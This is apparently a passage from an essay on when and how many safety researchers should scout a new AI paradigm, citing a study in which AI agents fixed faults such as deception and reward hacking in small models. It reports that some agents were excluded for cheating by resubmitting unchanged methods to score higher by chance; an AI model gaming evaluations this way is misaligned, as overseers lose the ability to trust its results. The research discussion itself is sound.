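The same automation could make late entry less of a disadvantage by doing in days what once took a safety team months. The best evidence is an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking.

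Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then multiplied these fractions together. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest cases. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

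For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents found a better method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running all five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200.

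Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gives the agents an advantage. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. The study also excluded 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

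The agents relied heavily on earlier human work, because people had already identified each fault and built benchmarks for it. In a new paradigm, no one would have done that work at first. Thirty minutes of training on one chip might also teach a robot planner nothing useful.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds to the sceptics' worry about handing research over to AI systems. On vague questions, such as whether a set of tests is enough to show that a system is safe, automated researchers could make errors that nobody notices, even without trying to deceive anyone. This seems more likely in a new paradigm, where people have little experience of how things go wrong.

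Automation lowers h for some tasks and raises it for others. Once a benchmark exists for a fault, agents can probably find a fix with little effort, even if they start late. But they can't recover records that nobody kept or persuade a dozen companies to change a format already in use.

The 6 points in the two-year example can be split equally between technical fixes, which lose 20 per cent of their value if the researcher starts late, and conventions, which lose 90 per cent. Each takes half a year. If she does both now, the total is still 2.2. If she postpones both, it is about 2.3, since she would do ordinary work next year instead of working on conventions. If she spends half of this year on conventions and half on current systems, and leaves the technical fixes until the paradigm arrives, the total is 2.43. An early entrant should therefore work on benchmarks, records and conventions,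 and leave most of the technical fixes until later.

### From one researcher to a whole field

A funder has to decide how many people to send. The first person to study a new paradigm can pick the most important open default, and the tenth has to look for something the others have missed. Suppose that, if the paradigm leads, the first entrant's year is worth 20, the second's 10, the third's about 7, and in general the nth person's 20/n. Each of them gives up a year of ordinary work on current systems. With t = 0.5, the number worth sending depends strongly on p:

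| Chance that the paradigm leads | Number of people worth sending |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 13 |

At 20 per cent, for example, the fourth person is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, slightly more than the 0.9 she gives up, but the fifth is worth only 0.8. In a field of several hundred, this justifies a few small scouting groups, with almost everyone staying on current systems.

The calculation assumes that people can see who else has entered. If 20 researchers each work out that the first entrant is very valuable and all enter together, most of them will waste their year. A public list of who is working on what would help, as would a funder who pays for a fixed number of places. A researcher who enters alone has nobody to check her work, and nobody may maintain her tools if she changes jobs, so two people may be worth more than twice as much as one.

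Scouts also preserve skills that the field might otherwise lose. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two periods when one approach displaced many others, first as deep learning spread around 2015 and again with transformers. Each time, researchers' expertise became more alike. If every safety researcher knows only transformers, none of them will be able to judge whether a proposal for a different system is sound.

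Personal fit can matter more than the general odds. A researcher who has built robots might achieve twice as much on world models as a typical entrant, which would halve the threshold for that researcher. An engineer who already maintains a widely used grading library can change a default herself, so the change is almost certain to be adopted. Someone whose main strength is getting safeguards into a product within months should usually stay with current systems, even if she finds the new paradigm more interesting.

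Scouting a new paradigm is riskier for a researcher's career than for the field. If each scouted paradigm has a 20% chance of becoming the leading one, about four scouts in five will spend a year on one that doesn't. A funder can expect this and still do well overall, but a young researcher with one unsuccessful project may struggle to find her next job. The funder could agree in advance to judge scouts by the quality of their tests and reports, whichever paradigm wins.

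### When to expand a bet or give it up

Before it starts, a scouting group should write down what would make it grow or stop. Otherwise, people who have spent a year learning a method will tend to find reasons to continue.

New evidence can change the answer quickly. At p = 0.2, the odds that the paradigm leads are 1 to 4, and early entry must be worth at least 4.5 ordinary years. Suppose a second large developer announces a major training run with the new method, and such an announcement is three times as likely if the method will lead than if it will not. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent, and the threshold falls to 1.8 years. If a year passes without an announcement, and the absence of one is twice as likely for a method that will fail, the chance drops to 11 per cent and the threshold rises to 8.5 years.

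The clearest signs of success arrive late. By the time several companies are selling products built on the method, p is close to one, but most of the defaults have probably become hard to change and a has fallen. The most useful signs, such as results that hold up in a model ten times bigger or a developer hiring a team to build shared tools, come before a large investment. A group should expand at that point, while it can still reach the people writing the first version.

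The group should also watch whether its own work has any effect. If the maintainers of the main library have rejected its proposals for good reasons, or nobody outside the group has used its tests after a year, then *a* is lower than the group hoped, even if the paradigm is doing well. A group can also leave because it has succeeded. Once a convention is the default and others maintain it, the remaining work is ordinary safety work on a leading system, which many more people can do.

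A group that leaves because a method has stalled should spend its last few weeks publishing its tests and a list of the defaults it found, with the names of the people who could change each one. If the method revives three years later, the next group can start from that work.
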